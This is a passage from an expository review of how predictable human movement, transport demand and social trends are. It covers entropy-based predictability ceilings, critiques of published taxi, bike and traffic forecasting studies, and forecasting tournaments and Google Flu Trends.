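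Xu, Yin and colleagues measured the error on real data from the Politehnica University of Bucharest, where phones had logged which other participants were nearby. For 22 people, the average ceiling on predicting whom they would meet next fell from 63 to 39 per cent once the bases matched. The same formula applies to sequences of people and sequences of places. In an artificial sequence where every item was new, so that the true predictability was close to zero, the formula with mismatched bases gave a ceiling above 35 per cent.

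Xu, Yin and colleagues also found that, even with matching bases, the estimator does badly on very random sequences, partly because Fano's curve is nearly flat at high entropy. If someone chooses at random among ten places, the true entropy is 3.32 bits and the best possible accuracy is 10 per cent. An estimate of 3.10 bits is only 7 per cent too low, yet it gives a ceiling of 30 per cent.

### Models that exceed the ceiling

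If a model beats a predictability ceiling, and not just by luck in a small test, the ceiling is wrong or belongs to a different task. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* (Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues, 2019) reported that recurrent neural networks beat the ceiling on three datasets. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and retain information about earlier items. The task was to predict the next place, without counting stays.

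| Data | Calculated ceiling | Best Markov model | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon, 100 people | 50% | 47% | 76% |
| Lake Geneva, 191 people | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| Beijing (GeoLife), 182 people | 43% | 40% | 70% |

Kulkarni and colleagues attribute the excess to long-range dependence, in which a visit can depend on much earlier ones. Suppose someone sees their parents every fourth Sunday and runs different errands in between. A network may learn to use the visit four weeks earlier to predict the next one. The Lempel-Ziv estimator matches only unbroken stretches that have occurred before, and each new errand breaks the match. The estimator would therefore overestimate the person's entropy and set the ceiling too low.

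They support this with a measure of how much knowing one visit reduces the uncertainty about another. In all three datasets, this measure declined slowly with the number of visits between the two, whereas it would have dropped quickly if only the last few visits mattered. They also found that a different version of Lempel-Ziv compression, which makes better use of distant repeats, gave lower entropies.

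Fano's inequality allows the guesser to use a person's whole history, and its derivation requires stable habits but not short memories. They therefore overstate their case when they say that the ceiling assumes people have no memory beyond their last few moves. Long-range dependence is a problem for the estimator, which needs far longer records to detect such patterns.

A more serious objection is that Kulkarni and colleagues calculated one ceiling for each dataset as a whole, but averaged the models' accuracy over individuals. The Lyon data as a whole contain 2,651 places and have an estimated entropy of 6.63 bits, equivalent to choosing among 99 equally likely places, which is implausibly many for one resident deciding where to go after work. A network that predicts individuals may therefore easily exceed the dataset's ceiling without exceeding the ceiling for any individual. Kulkarni and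 colleagues also list an accuracy of 75.8 per cent for Ikanovic and Mollgaard's Markov model, which would put it above its own ceiling of 71 per cent, but Ikanovic and Mollgaard reported 39.8 per cent.

Han, Sun and Zheng, in *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility*, studied car trips as sequences of road segments. They calculated a ceiling of about 82 per cent for predicting the next segment, but an existing neural network was right 87.8 per cent of the time. In this case, the obvious explanation is that the ceiling was estimated wrongly. A city has tens of thousands of road segments and the average trip covered only 35, so the estimator had little chance of finding repeats. The researchers joined trips to make longer sequences, but they acknowledge that joining can itself distort the entropy.

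The same may be true of the best-known test of the ceiling, which Lu, Wetter and colleagues carried out on the phone records of 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire over five months. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, the calculated ceiling was 88 per cent, but a simple Markov model exceeded it, reaching 91 per cent. Lu and colleagues thought the model exceeded the ceilings of people whose habits had changed during the study. Kulkarni and colleagues reply that changing habits should make people harder to predict.

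Both points can be right, because a change of habits affects a model and the estimator differently. If someone moves to another town, a model that predicts "same as yesterday" makes one mistake and then recovers, while the estimator recovers only as new stretches of the record repeat. Short records widen this difference. Suppose that over 150 nights a person sleeps in the same district every night except the 76th. Always predicting that district is right 99 per cent of the time, but the Lempel-Ziv estimate of entropy is 0.25 bits, which with two places gives a ceiling of 96 per cent. This simple rule exceeds the calculated ceiling even though the person's movements contain no hidden patterns.

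Models can also legitimately exceed a ceiling by using information that a next-place record like ABAC leaves out, such as the time of each visit. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *BER-PEF*, measured how much such information helps, using data from Foursquare, where people "check in" to the places they visit. Adding the time of each visit and the type of place, such as a café or a station, raised a neural network's accuracy in New York from 36 to about 40 per cent. In Tokyo, adding the type of place alone raised it from 35 to 40.5 per cent.

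### Estimating the ceiling without entropy

The ceiling can be estimated without entropy. *Equivalence between Time Series Predictability and Bayes Error Rate* (2022) proves that the highest possible accuracy equals one minus the Bayes error rate, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with the given information. Statisticians have worked on estimating that error since the 1960s. One approach is to look for past situations that resemble the present one. If people with almost identical recent histories went to the same place seven times out of ten, the best possible predictor would be wrong about 30 per cent of the time.

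Xu, Ding and colleagues compared the two approaches on the Foursquare data. Since nobody knows the true ceiling, they made the task harder in controlled steps by replacing a growing share of the answers with random ones, and checked whether each estimate fell as it should. They also compared the estimates with the highest accuracy that any of three models reached. The Lempel-Ziv ceilings rose and fell with this accuracy, but differed from it by 44 percentage points on average and were mostly higher. The best of the Bayes estimates differed from it by about one point.

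A close match doesn't prove that an estimate is right, because a better model might later beat both. Xu, Ding and colleagues also applied the Bayes estimates to summaries of people's movements produced by a neural network. If a summary omits something useful, the estimate counts the resulting errors as unavoidable. Still, the comparison shows that the entropy method can give a ceiling that is far too high for check-ins, just as it gave one that was too low for car trips. Researchers should check a calculated ceiling before treating the gap between it and a model's accuracy as room for improvement.

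### The accuracy of current systems

Published accuracies for location prediction range from under 40 to over 90 per cent, and differences between tasks explain much of that range. Cuttone and colleagues note that the 91 per cent in Côte d'Ivoire was for predicting the last location of the day, and only to the nearest prefecture, an area the size of a county. Most people spend most nights in the same county. On a US university campus, where researchers tracked phones and laptops by their wireless connections, the best Markov model had a median accuracy of 65 to 72 per cent.

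Systems from 2026 do much worse on harder tasks. Xu, Ding and colleagues built a network that predicted the exact place of the next check-in, out of almost 500, 38 per cent of the time in both New York and Tokyo. A simple model based on short sequences was right 23 per cent of the time in New York and 21 per cent in Tokyo. Given ten guesses, the network included the right place 72 per cent of the time in New York and 76 per cent in Tokyo. These tests used small, controlled samples. For the same two cities, Xu, Ding and colleagues treat 61 and 63 per cent as the best accuracy achieved so far.

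Many researchers report only whether the right place is among a model's top ten guesses. *TraXion* (2026) presents a model of the same name that learns general patterns from movement records before it is trained for a specific task. On check-ins in Tokyo, Stockholm and Austin, its top ten guesses included the next place 5 to 9 percentage points more often than those of the strongest earlier models.

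The researchers also compared TraXion with Mobility-LLM, a system built on a language model, at predicting the place and time of the next visit together. Mobility-LLM had the right place among its ten guesses only 5 to 8 per cent of the time. TraXion did four to six times better but still missed the right place in about half of cases or more. Mobility-LLM was much better at timing, and predicted the time to within an hour in 43 to 62 per cent of cases.

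Language models can use general knowledge that a person's own record lacks, such as what people tend to do near a station at lunchtime. *Towards Efficient and Evidence-grounded Mobility Prediction with LLM-Driven Agent* (2026) describes a system that relies on this knowledge. One of the paper's datasets divides a region of Japan into anonymous squares 500 metres wide, so the researchers had a language model describe each square from the kinds of shops and services in it. They compared the system with two conventional neural networks and four other methods based on language models, and tested all of them on movements that came after those used for training.

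In *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026), language models had to predict where people would go after 2 p.m. on a particular Monday. They ranked 100 places, one of which was the right one, so a random guess would be right 1 per cent of the time. The task was easier in one way, because the right answer was always on the list, even if the person had never been there before. It was harder in other ways, because the test left out everyone who stayed put that afternoon, and in one version the 99 wrong answers were the places nearest to the person, which made distance a poor clue. Such a test can be used to rank models, but its scores can't be compared with a ceiling calculated from a person's full record.

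### Months and years ahead

All these predictions concern the next hour or the next move. Predictions of a person's location months ahead cannot use their current location and have to rely on their habits. For the next few weeks, the usual-place rule of Song et al. is a reasonable starting point, since a person's location at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday depends little on where they were the night before.

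Adam Sadilek and John Krumm took this approach much further in *Far Out* (2012). They described each day as a combination of a few typical days, learned how these depended on factors such as the day of the week, and used them to predict locations at a given future time. They tested the method on GPS data from 703 people and vehicles and reported high accuracy even years ahead. But the data covered about 32,000 days in total, an average of 46 per subject, and few subjects can have had records long enough to test predictions years ahead.

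In 2023 the organisers of the HuMob Challenge, a prediction contest, released the movements of 100,000 people in Japan over 75 days, in 500-metre squares and half-hour steps. For 20,000 of these people they withheld the last 15 days, which contestants had to predict. The scoring gave partial credit for near misses, so the scores cannot be compared directly with the share of correct guesses.

Over longer periods the habits themselves change. One student in Cuttone and colleagues' data moved home in the twentieth week, and their whole weekly pattern changed. In *Evidence for a conserved quantity in human mobility* (2018), Laura Alessandretti and colleagues studied about 40,000 people and found that people have about 25 familiar places at any time, a number that stays roughly constant even as the places change. When someone starts going to a new gym, they tend to drop another place.

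A forecaster can therefore say with some confidence that a person will have about 25 familiar places in three years, but a list of today's places will be increasingly out of date. How quickly accuracy declines probably depends more on house moves and new jobs than on the small variations in daily routine that limit next-place prediction.

### After an earthquake and during a lockdown

The January 2010 earthquake in Haiti disrupted habits far more abruptly. In *Predictability of Population Displacement after the 2010 Haiti Earthquake* (2012), Xin Lu, Linus Bengtsson and Petter Holme used phone records to track the movements of 1.9 million people. Within 19 days of the earthquake, the population of the capital, Port-au-Prince, had fallen by an estimated 23 per cent. Cuttone and colleagues report that the calculated ceiling remained as high as 85 per cent, although Lu and colleagues had expected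 people's movements to become less predictable.

The ideal guesser keeps learning where people have gone, so a family that flees to a relative's village and stays there soon becomes easy to predict again. The result therefore doesn't show that someone could have predicted the movements before the earthquake. The destinations are stronger evidence of advance predictability, because people who left the capital tended to go to places where they already had social ties, and their earlier movements held useful clues about where they would flee. A relief agency with those records could have made a reasonable guess at where help would be needed, even though the records gave no warning of the earthquake.

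The COVID-19 lockdowns show even more clearly how much predictability depends on the horizon. If a lockdown raises the time someone spends at home from 14 to 22 hours a day, the accuracy of always guessing "home" rises from 58 to 92 per cent, and predicting the next interval becomes easier. Yet a forecaster using 2019 habits to predict where office workers would be on a weekday morning in April 2020 would have been wrong about most of those whose offices had closed.

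## Forecasting many people at once: taxi demand in the next hour, travel and social trends over years

A taxi company needs to know how many residents will want a ride at six o'clock, not which ones. Such totals are easier to predict than individual behaviour as long as people act independently. But in forecasts for months or years ahead, most of the error comes from changes that affect many people at once, such as a recession or a new competitor.

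### How individual errors cancel

If each of 1,000 people has a 0.05 probability of hailing a taxi in the next hour, independently of the others, the expected total is 50. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual total typically falls from 50, is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 6.9, or 14 per cent of the expected total. With 100,000 people, the expected total grows a hundredfold to 5,000, but the standard deviation grows only tenfold to 69, or 1.4 per cent of the expected total.

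Now suppose that the weather raises or lowers everyone's probability together, typically by 10 per cent. On a wet evening, for example, it might be 0.055 instead of 0.05. For N people with an average probability p and a shared shock of relative size s, the typical relative error in the total is about

√((1 − p) / (Np) + s²).

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not.

| People | Expected total | Error if people act independently | Error with a shared shock of 10% |
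|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 13.8% | 17.0% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| 10,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.0% |

Beyond 100,000 people, a larger population makes demand almost no easier to predict. A good weather forecast would still help by removing much of the shared error, but it would do little about the independent error, which the company could reduce only by knowing each person's plans.

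Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do operators need deep learning to forecast shared-bike demand around metro stations?*, found this pattern in Shanghai. They studied hourly bike trips around 342 metro stations over 20 days in December 2022, when China had just relaxed its COVID-19 controls and infections were spreading quickly. People across the city locked or unlocked shared bikes 1.2 million times on 12 December, but only 0.3 million times on 24 December. Adding data on metro passengers to the forecasts reduced the error by only 1 to 3 per cent at individual stations, but by 10 to 34 per cent for the network as a whole.

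Most of this difference arises because random variation is proportionally smaller in larger counts. The average station had 1.9 departures an hour. If riders decide independently, such a count typically varies by √1.9, or about 1.4 trips, which is 73 per cent of the average. No information about the state of the city can remove that variation. For all the stations together, the same random variation is only about 4 per cent of the average, so the slump in travel accounted for much more of the error. Metro ridership fell in the same slump, so it was useful for predicting the total.

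### Taxi pick-ups in Manhattan

In *Predicting Taxi Demand at High Spatial Resolution*, Zhao, Khryashchev and colleagues (2016) applied the method of Song et al. to buildings instead of people. They assigned each of 13.8 million yellow-taxi pick-ups in New York in June 2014 to the nearest building within 200 feet (61 metres), then kept the 9,940 Manhattan sites with at least five pick-ups a day. They call these sites "building blocks", although most are single plots of land rather than city blocks.

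For each block, they counted the pick-ups in every hour and rounded the count down to a multiple of ten, so 620 to 629 all became 620. They then treated the sequence of hourly counts like a person's sequence of phone towers, estimating its entropy rate and using Fano's inequality to convert that into a ceiling on predictability, which averaged 83 per cent.

To see how close real methods could come, they trained three predictors on three weeks of data and tested them on the fourth, at 100 blocks and 12 times. The Markov predictor finds earlier occasions when the last three hourly counts were the same as now, and predicts the count that most often came next. Another predictor uses a compression algorithm to find repeated sequences of varying length. The third is a small neural network that also uses the weather, the hour and the day of the week.

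In the tenth of blocks with the highest ceilings, the Markov predictor was 89 per cent accurate. This was 11 per cent better than the neural network, and the Markov predictor needed only 0.03 per cent of the computing time. In the tenth with the lowest ceilings, where the ceiling was about 72 per cent, the neural network did best, at 70 per cent accuracy. Zhao and colleagues conclude that real methods can approach the ceiling, and that knowing a block's ceiling helps in choosing a method.

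However, their accuracy measures how close the forecasts are to the actual demand, while the ceiling limits the share of forecasts that are correct. If d is the actual demand and f the forecast, they define the error as |d − f| / (d + f + c), where c is a constant that prevents division by zero, and subtract the average error from 1 to get the accuracy. A forecast of 40 when the actual number is 50 has an error of about 10/90, or 11 per cent, so it counts as 89 per cent accurate. Under the ceiling's definition it is wrong, so a predictor could be one group out every time and score 89 per cent even though none of its forecasts were correct.

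A later version of the study, *Predicting Taxi and Uber Demand in Cities* (Zhao, Khryashchev and Vo, 2021), added two more predictors, one of them an LSTM, a kind of recurrent neural network. The table converts their errors into accuracies.

| Blocks, by height of ceiling | Average ceiling | Markov | Simple neural network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 70% | 57% | 72% | 73% |
| Fifth tenth | 83% | 73% | 65% | 63% |
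| Highest tenth | 92% | 86% | 85% | 72% |

In the lowest tenth, both neural networks appear to beat the ceiling. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the networks' use of weather data and long-term patterns, and the ceiling does leave out weather. But a score that gives credit for near misses could exceed the ceiling without any extra information, so the comparison can't show how close any method came to it.

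They also recommend the LSTM for blocks with a ceiling below 83 per cent and the Markov predictor for the others. They describe this finding as general after testing it on Citi Bike, New York's bike-share system, but the Citi Bike results don't support that. When they sorted 328 stations into tenths by their ceilings, the simple neural network had a lower error than the Markov predictor in all ten, though the Markov predictor was faster.

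### Uber and yellow taxis

In their 2021 paper, Zhao and colleagues also conclude that demand for Uber is easier to predict than demand for yellow taxis. They suggest this is because Uber drivers go where a customer has requested a ride, whereas taxi drivers mostly cruise at random, so Uber pick-ups follow people's routines more closely.

Other figures in the same paper contradict this conclusion. New York had only 663,845 Uber pick-ups in June 2014, about 5 per cent of the yellow-taxi total and too few to analyse by building. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the two services by neighbourhood, and reported higher ceilings for Uber. But their detailed tables, which sort each service's neighbourhoods into tenths by ceiling, show higher ceilings for yellow taxis in every tenth. In the lowest tenth, the ceiling is 92 per cent for yellow taxis and 81 per cent for Uber.

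We can learn little about passengers' habits from these ceilings. Many neighbourhoods had fewer than ten Uber pick-ups in most hours, and those hours all fall into the same group, "0 to 9". At least four in ten Uber neighbourhoods had ceilings of 98 per cent or more, probably because hardly anyone there used Uber yet.

### The effect of grouping

How often a forecast is right depends on how coarsely the counts are grouped. For the 1,000 people who each hail a taxi with a probability of 0.05, the best guess of the exact number of taxis is 50, which is right about 6 per cent of the time. If the counts are grouped in tens, the best guess is "50 to 59", which is right about 43 per cent of the time. If they are grouped in hundreds, "0 to 99" is practically always right. The people are equally predictable in all three cases. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the ceilings for taxis rose when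 they grouped the counts more coarsely.

With 100,000 people, the best guess at which group of ten contains the total is correct only about 6 per cent of the time, although the total is typically within 1.4 per cent of its expected value. Judged by the share of correct guesses, the larger population looks harder to predict, but for a taxi company it is much easier. Measures of the size of the error therefore suit totals better.

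It is also unclear whether the 83 per cent ceiling refers to groups of ten. After Zhao and colleagues excluded the quieter sites, 11.6 million pick-ups remained, an average of only 1.6 per block per hour. In groups of ten, most hours at most blocks would fall in the "0 to 9" group, so the ceiling should be close to 100 per cent. Yet they report that the typical block had about 12 different levels of demand, which in groups of ten would require at least one hour with 110 or more pick-ups. The entropies may therefore come from ungrouped counts, in which case 83 per cent would be the ceiling for predicting the exact number of pick-ups.

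### Which logarithm?

It is also unclear which units the 2016 paper used for entropy. Its printed formula for estimating entropy uses a natural logarithm, but its equation for converting entropy into a ceiling uses base-2 logarithms. The same mismatch has made behaviour look too predictable in other studies. In the paper's example, an entropy of 1.40 and nine levels of demand give a ceiling of 78 per cent, which is correct if the 1.40 is in bits. If it came from the printed formula, it is in natural units and equals 2.02 bits, which gives a ceiling of about 64 per cent.

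The mistake may be only in the text and not in the computer code, as sometimes happens. The 2021 version repeats both formulas and adds an example with two short sequences, whose entropies it gives as 0.82 and 1.00. Those values come from natural logarithms; base 2 would give 1.19 and 1.44. This makes an error in the taxi calculation more likely, but confirms one only in the example. The 83 per cent may therefore be too high, but someone would have to check the calculation for the taxi data to find out.

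### People who did not get a taxi

Pick-ups measure met demand, the number of people who wanted a taxi and found one. On a rainy evening, demand may double, but a city with 13,000 taxis can't serve twice as many passengers if most of its taxis are already full. The number of pick-ups then changes little, which makes it easier to predict than the number of people who want a taxi. Bike-share data have the same problem, because a station with no bikes records no departures, however many people want a bike.

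Companies want to know about unmet demand because it means they are losing customers. In *Inferring Unmet Human Mobility Demand with Multi-Source Urban Data*, Zhao, Zheng and Vo use Uber rides as a proxy for unmet demand, assuming that people turn to Uber when taxis and public transport don't meet their needs. They found a correlation of 0.82 between hourly Uber and yellow-taxi pick-ups across 184 neighbourhoods, and concluded that unmet demand is proportional to met demand.

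That is a large step, because both services are busy in Midtown Manhattan at six in the evening and quiet in a sleepy suburb at four in the morning, which alone would produce a high correlation. Many people also choose Uber because they prefer it. Zhao, Zheng and Vo propose a model borrowed from hydrology, in which unmet demand builds up like water in a reservoir, but they did not test it.

### Shared bikes and busy roads

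Other studies of city transport confirm that a high ceiling can simply mean that little happens. In *Understanding the demand predictability of bike share systems*, Yin, Hardaway and colleagues (2023) calculated ceilings for 534 bike-share stations in Chicago from a year of rentals, counted in four-hour intervals without grouping the counts. The ceilings formed two clusters, one near 65 per cent and the other near 100 per cent. The stations in the upper cluster were mostly in the suburbs, and their counts were almost always zero because hardly anyone rented a bike there. The less predictable stations were mostly downtown.

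Yin and colleagues also tested two forecasting models over five days. They counted a forecast as correct if it was within 10 per cent of the actual number of bikes, so when that number was below ten, the forecast had to be exact. At stations with ceilings between 65 and 80 per cent, both models were right less than half the time. This is consistent with the ceilings, but it doesn't show how much closer to them a better model could get.

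Shorter intervals raised the ceiling at the less predictable stations, so Yin and colleagues suggest that operators count bikes more often there to make demand more predictable. The improvement is partly due to hourly counts having fewer likely values, which makes exact guesses easier without making riders more predictable. Suppose that people take an average of 12 bikes a day from a station, independently and with equal probability at every hour. The best guess of the daily total is exactly right 11 per cent of the time, while a guess of zero for the next hour is right 61 per cent of the time. But the daily total typically differs from its average by only 29 per cent, and the hourly count by 141 per cent. Frequent counts do help an operator notice sooner that a station is running out of bikes.

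In *Predictability of road traffic and congestion in urban areas*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2014) used GPS records from more than 20,000 Beijing taxis to calculate the average speed on each kilometre of three ring roads. On the innermost road, with speeds grouped into classes 20 km/h wide, the ceiling on predictability was about 83 per cent. This matches the figure for Manhattan taxis only by coincidence, since the Manhattan figure is for predicting the number of pick-ups.

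Wang and colleagues found that the ceiling on predictability fell when they used very narrow speed classes or very short stretches of road. They attribute this to having too few taxis in each class or stretch, and argue that traffic is highly predictable at any resolution if the data are good enough. But narrower classes would lower the ceiling even with perfect data, just as an exact number of taxis is harder to guess than a range of ten.

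They found that traffic moving at intermediate speeds is the hardest to predict because it can either speed up or slow down, whereas a complete jam can only continue or ease and free-flowing traffic can only continue or slow down. Traffic was about as predictable on weekends as on weekdays, even though the patterns were quite different.

Li, Knoop and van Lint (2022), in *Estimate the limit of predictability in short-term traffic forecasting*, avoided classes altogether and calculated a limit on the size of the error. Their method uses a version of entropy for quantities that vary continuously. If h is the uncertainty that remains about the traffic once the forecaster knows the recent past, measured with natural logarithms, then the mean squared error of any forecast is at least

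e^(2h) / (2πe).

For a bell-shaped distribution, this minimum equals the variance. For example, if the number of vehicles varies around the best forecast with a standard deviation of 60, h is 5.51 and the formula gives 3,600, which is 60 squared.

They applied the formula to the ring road around Rotterdam on 233 working days, with a separate estimate for each time of day. They predicted the total number of vehicles on the road from the previous 30 minutes of data. At about 5.30 p.m., the lowest possible error rose from 60 vehicles to as many as 160 when the forecast horizon lengthened to 20 minutes. The models they tested, including an LSTM, came close to this limit but did not beat it.

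The limit depends on what the road sensors measure. When Li and colleagues predicted speeds on separate stretches of the ring road, a busy slip road from the city was one of the least predictable places. They attribute this mainly to missing data on how many drivers were about to join, so sensors on the surrounding streets might lower the limit. They also shuffled the records before dividing them into training and test sets. Both sets therefore come from the same conditions, but the results can't show how well the models, or the limit itself, would hold up a year later.

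### The best short-term forecasts

Many recent forecasting systems are general models trained in advance on many kinds of time series. In *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026) tested Amazon's Chronos-2 on ten transport datasets without training it further, and gave it only the previous week of data. On most of the datasets, it matched or beat neural networks designed and trained for the task.

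In one test, models forecast Citi Bike trips in New York in half-hour intervals, up to six hours ahead. Chronos-2 had an average error of 1.57 trips per station, compared with 1.74 for the best specialised network. But a simple historical average, with an error of 1.73, beat all seven specialised models, and Chronos-2 improved on it by only 9 per cent.

A second set of New York bike data shows the effect of the horizon. The figures are average errors in trips per hour.

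| | 1 hour ahead | 2 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 5.97 | 5.97 | 5.97 |
| Historical average with a linear regression | 5.10 | 5.45 | 5.56 |
| Best specialised network | 4.81 | 5.61 | 6.99 |
| Chronos-2 | 4.78 | 4.79 | 4.76 |

The specialised network is almost as good as Chronos-2 for the next hour, but three hours ahead it is worse than the historical average. Chronos-2 is equally accurate at all three horizons, which suggests that it relies mostly on the daily and weekly rhythm, since that is as useful for forecasting three hours ahead as one. Chronos-2 did less well on traffic speeds in Los Angeles. An hour ahead, its error was 4.7 miles per hour, compared with 4.2 for the historical average and 3.6 for a specialised network that uses the layout of the roads.

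Other researchers report a larger advantage for complex models. In *TS-Mob*, a 2025 paper, pretrained models beat specialised networks on data from New York bikes and Beijing taxis, and both did much better than classical methods. But the comparison left out the average for the same time of the week, the baseline that does so well for Citi Bike. The classical methods it included were a moving average and two standard time-series models.

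Pang and colleagues likewise argue that researchers in their field often compare a new model that uses extra data with simple baselines that lack those data, so nobody can tell whether the model or the data made the difference. Some members of the team had previously reported that a complex network with metro data reduced errors in Shanghai by 24 to 35 per cent compared with a historical average. In the new study, the team built a better statistical method, which multiplies the usual demand for each hour by the ratio of recent to normal demand. On the same raw data, its error was 16 to 41 per cent lower than the network's published error.

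When every model had the same data, the statistical method was as accurate as the best neural network at individual stations and had the lowest average error for the whole network of stations. Pang and colleagues trained a neural network to correct the statistical forecasts, but there was almost nothing it could correct. Combining neural networks with the statistical method still helped at the busiest stations, where chance accounts for less of the variation. The data cover 20 unusual days in one city, but the results agree with those from New York: much of what is predictable about demand in the next few hours follows from its usual rhythm and recent level.

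### New York taxis over ten years

The rhythm of taxi demand can last while its level changes greatly. Yellow taxis in New York made 13.8 million pick-ups in June 2014 but only about 6.9 million in June 2019, according to the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission. Over the same period, Uber and its competitors grew from fewer than a million pick-ups a month to about 21 million. A 2014 forecast that assumed no change would have predicted twice the actual number of yellow-taxi rides in 2019, but only about half the total for both kinds of ride.

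Singh (2025), in *Forecasting NYC Yellow Taxi Ridership Decline*, found that the number of passengers per day fell steadily from 2017 to 2019, by about 200 each day. After removing this trend and the seasonal cycles, Singh got the best results from a very simple model, which predicts each day's deviation from normal using the previous day's. Its typical error was 34,880 passengers, or 8 per cent of the daily average of 438,000.

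If each passenger had decided independently whether to take a taxi, the daily total would have varied by about 660, or 0.15 per cent. The actual error was about 50 times as large, so nearly all of it must come from causes that many passengers shared, such as storms and public holidays, or from faults in the model.

Singh's trend described three years well, but it contained no information about what would end it. In April 2020, during the pandemic, yellow taxis made about 240,000 pick-ups, or 8,000 a day, 97 per cent fewer than a year earlier. The trend would have implied about 300,000 passengers a day. If continued further, the same straight line reaches zero in the middle of 2024, a year in which yellow taxis made more than 100,000 trips a day.

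Policy can also cause a shared shock, and the error in a forecast can then help estimate the policy's effect. On 5 January 2025, New York began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) trained models on earlier data to forecast how people would have travelled without the charge, and treated the difference from actual travel as the charge's effect. Public transport gained passengers, while travel overall fell by about 2.1 million trips. This assumes the models would otherwise have stayed accurate. If another change had affected travel at the same time, the method would have attributed its effect to the charge as well.

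### Forecasts for new roads and railways

Governments rely on forecasts several years ahead when deciding whether to build a road or railway. In *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared such forecasts with actual traffic for 210 projects in 14 countries. For half of the road projects, traffic differed from the forecast by more than 20 per cent, and for a quarter by more than 40 per cent. The railway forecasts were much worse. Nine out of ten were too high, and on average they were about double the actual number of passengers.

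If the errors came only from chance, about as many forecasts should be too high as too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that some of the railway forecasts were too high because the projects' promoters wanted them to go ahead. Such errors are not evidence of how predictable passengers are.

*The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* (2022), by Jawad Hoque, Gregory Erhardt and colleagues, covers a larger collection of 1,291 road projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic was on average 6 per cent below the forecast, and the typical error in either direction was 17 per cent. On a road with 50,000 vehicles a day, the error would be less than half a per cent if it came only from drivers' independent decisions.

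Hoque and colleagues identified one of the shared causes as the high unemployment that followed the financial crisis of 2008. Many of the roads opened in those years, when fewer people drove to work. After adjusting for unemployment, they estimate that traffic would have been 1 per cent above the forecasts on average, instead of 6 per cent below. A recession affects almost every road in a country at once, so averaging over more roads doesn't remove the error it causes. Forecasts were more accurate over shorter periods and for busier roads, and they have improved over time. The researchers recommend that planners give a range of likely outcomes instead of a single number.

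### Social scientists against simple models

The Forecasting Collaborative, an international group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, tested whether experts' knowledge of why societies change helps them forecast better than a trend line. In its study, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), teams of social scientists predicted monthly figures for the United States, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, the mood of social media posts, and racial and gender bias.

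In the first tournament, 86 teams received data for the previous 39 months and forecast the year from May 2020. Six months later, 120 teams took part in a second tournament, in which earlier participants could update their forecasts using the latest figures. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those from three simple rules: that the figure would equal its historical average, that it would follow a straight line, or that it would change at random from its last value. They also asked 802 members of the public for predictions.

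On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than the simple rules or the combined forecasts of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the specific subject, drew on several disciplines, used simpler models and started from past data. These are correlations, so they don't prove that a team would improve by changing its methods.

The first year of the pandemic was a hard time for such a test, and experts might have more of an advantage in a calmer year. But the simple rules were tested in the same year and didn't use any knowledge of pandemics either. The targets were also averages over many people, in which individual quirks largely cancel out, so forecasters had to predict how the population would change as a whole. Much social science studies why people differ from one another, and that knowledge may be of little help in predicting such changes.

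### When the clue changes its meaning

A forecast can also fail because the relation between a clue and what it predicts has changed. The best-known example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the current level of flu in the United States from Google searches. Jeremy Ginsberg and colleagues at Google and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009). They tested 50 million common search terms and kept the 45 that best matched the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The official figures took one to two weeks to appear, while Google could estimate this share within about a day.

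The system missed the start of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009, and Google revised it. But *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani, reports that it later overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013, its estimates were more than double the official figures.

Lazer and colleagues give two main explanations. First, with 50 million search terms and only 1,152 data points, some terms were bound to match the course of past epidemics by chance. For example, the original researchers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, whose season falls in winter. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. It began to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who entered symptoms. This probably led more healthy people to search for flu, making a search for "flu treatment"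 weaker evidence of illness in 2012 than in 2008.

Flu could still be predicted despite both problems. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple projection from official figures several weeks old was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Combining the two roughly halved Google's average error, so the searches did contain useful information, as long as someone kept correcting the estimates against actual visits to doctors. In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (2022), Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested an even simpler rule, which assumes that the share of visits this week will be the same as in the most recent week with data. This rule was also more accurate than Google Flu Trends, although it can't anticipate the start of an epidemic. Each new official figure corrects it, whereas Google's model kept relying on a relation between searches and illness that no longer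 held.

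## Contests and large-scale tests that predict life outcomes from surveys and registers

Courts, schools and child-protection agencies need predictions about individuals, so they cannot rely on errors cancelling out as they would in a population total. Researchers have tested such predictions on a large scale, often through contests. The best models usually do better than guessing the average, but often not by much, and very simple models do almost as well.

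### How a prediction contest works

In these contests, the organiser gives every team the same data about a group of people, including what later happened to some of them. The teams predict what happened to the others, and the organiser scores the predictions by the same measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace this design to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s to check whether the artificial intelligence research it funded was making progress.

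A single team may fail to predict something because it chose a poor method or made a mistake, or succeed because it tried many models and reported the one that happened to fit. A contest makes these explanations less likely, because many teams try different methods and none can see the outcomes used for the final scores.

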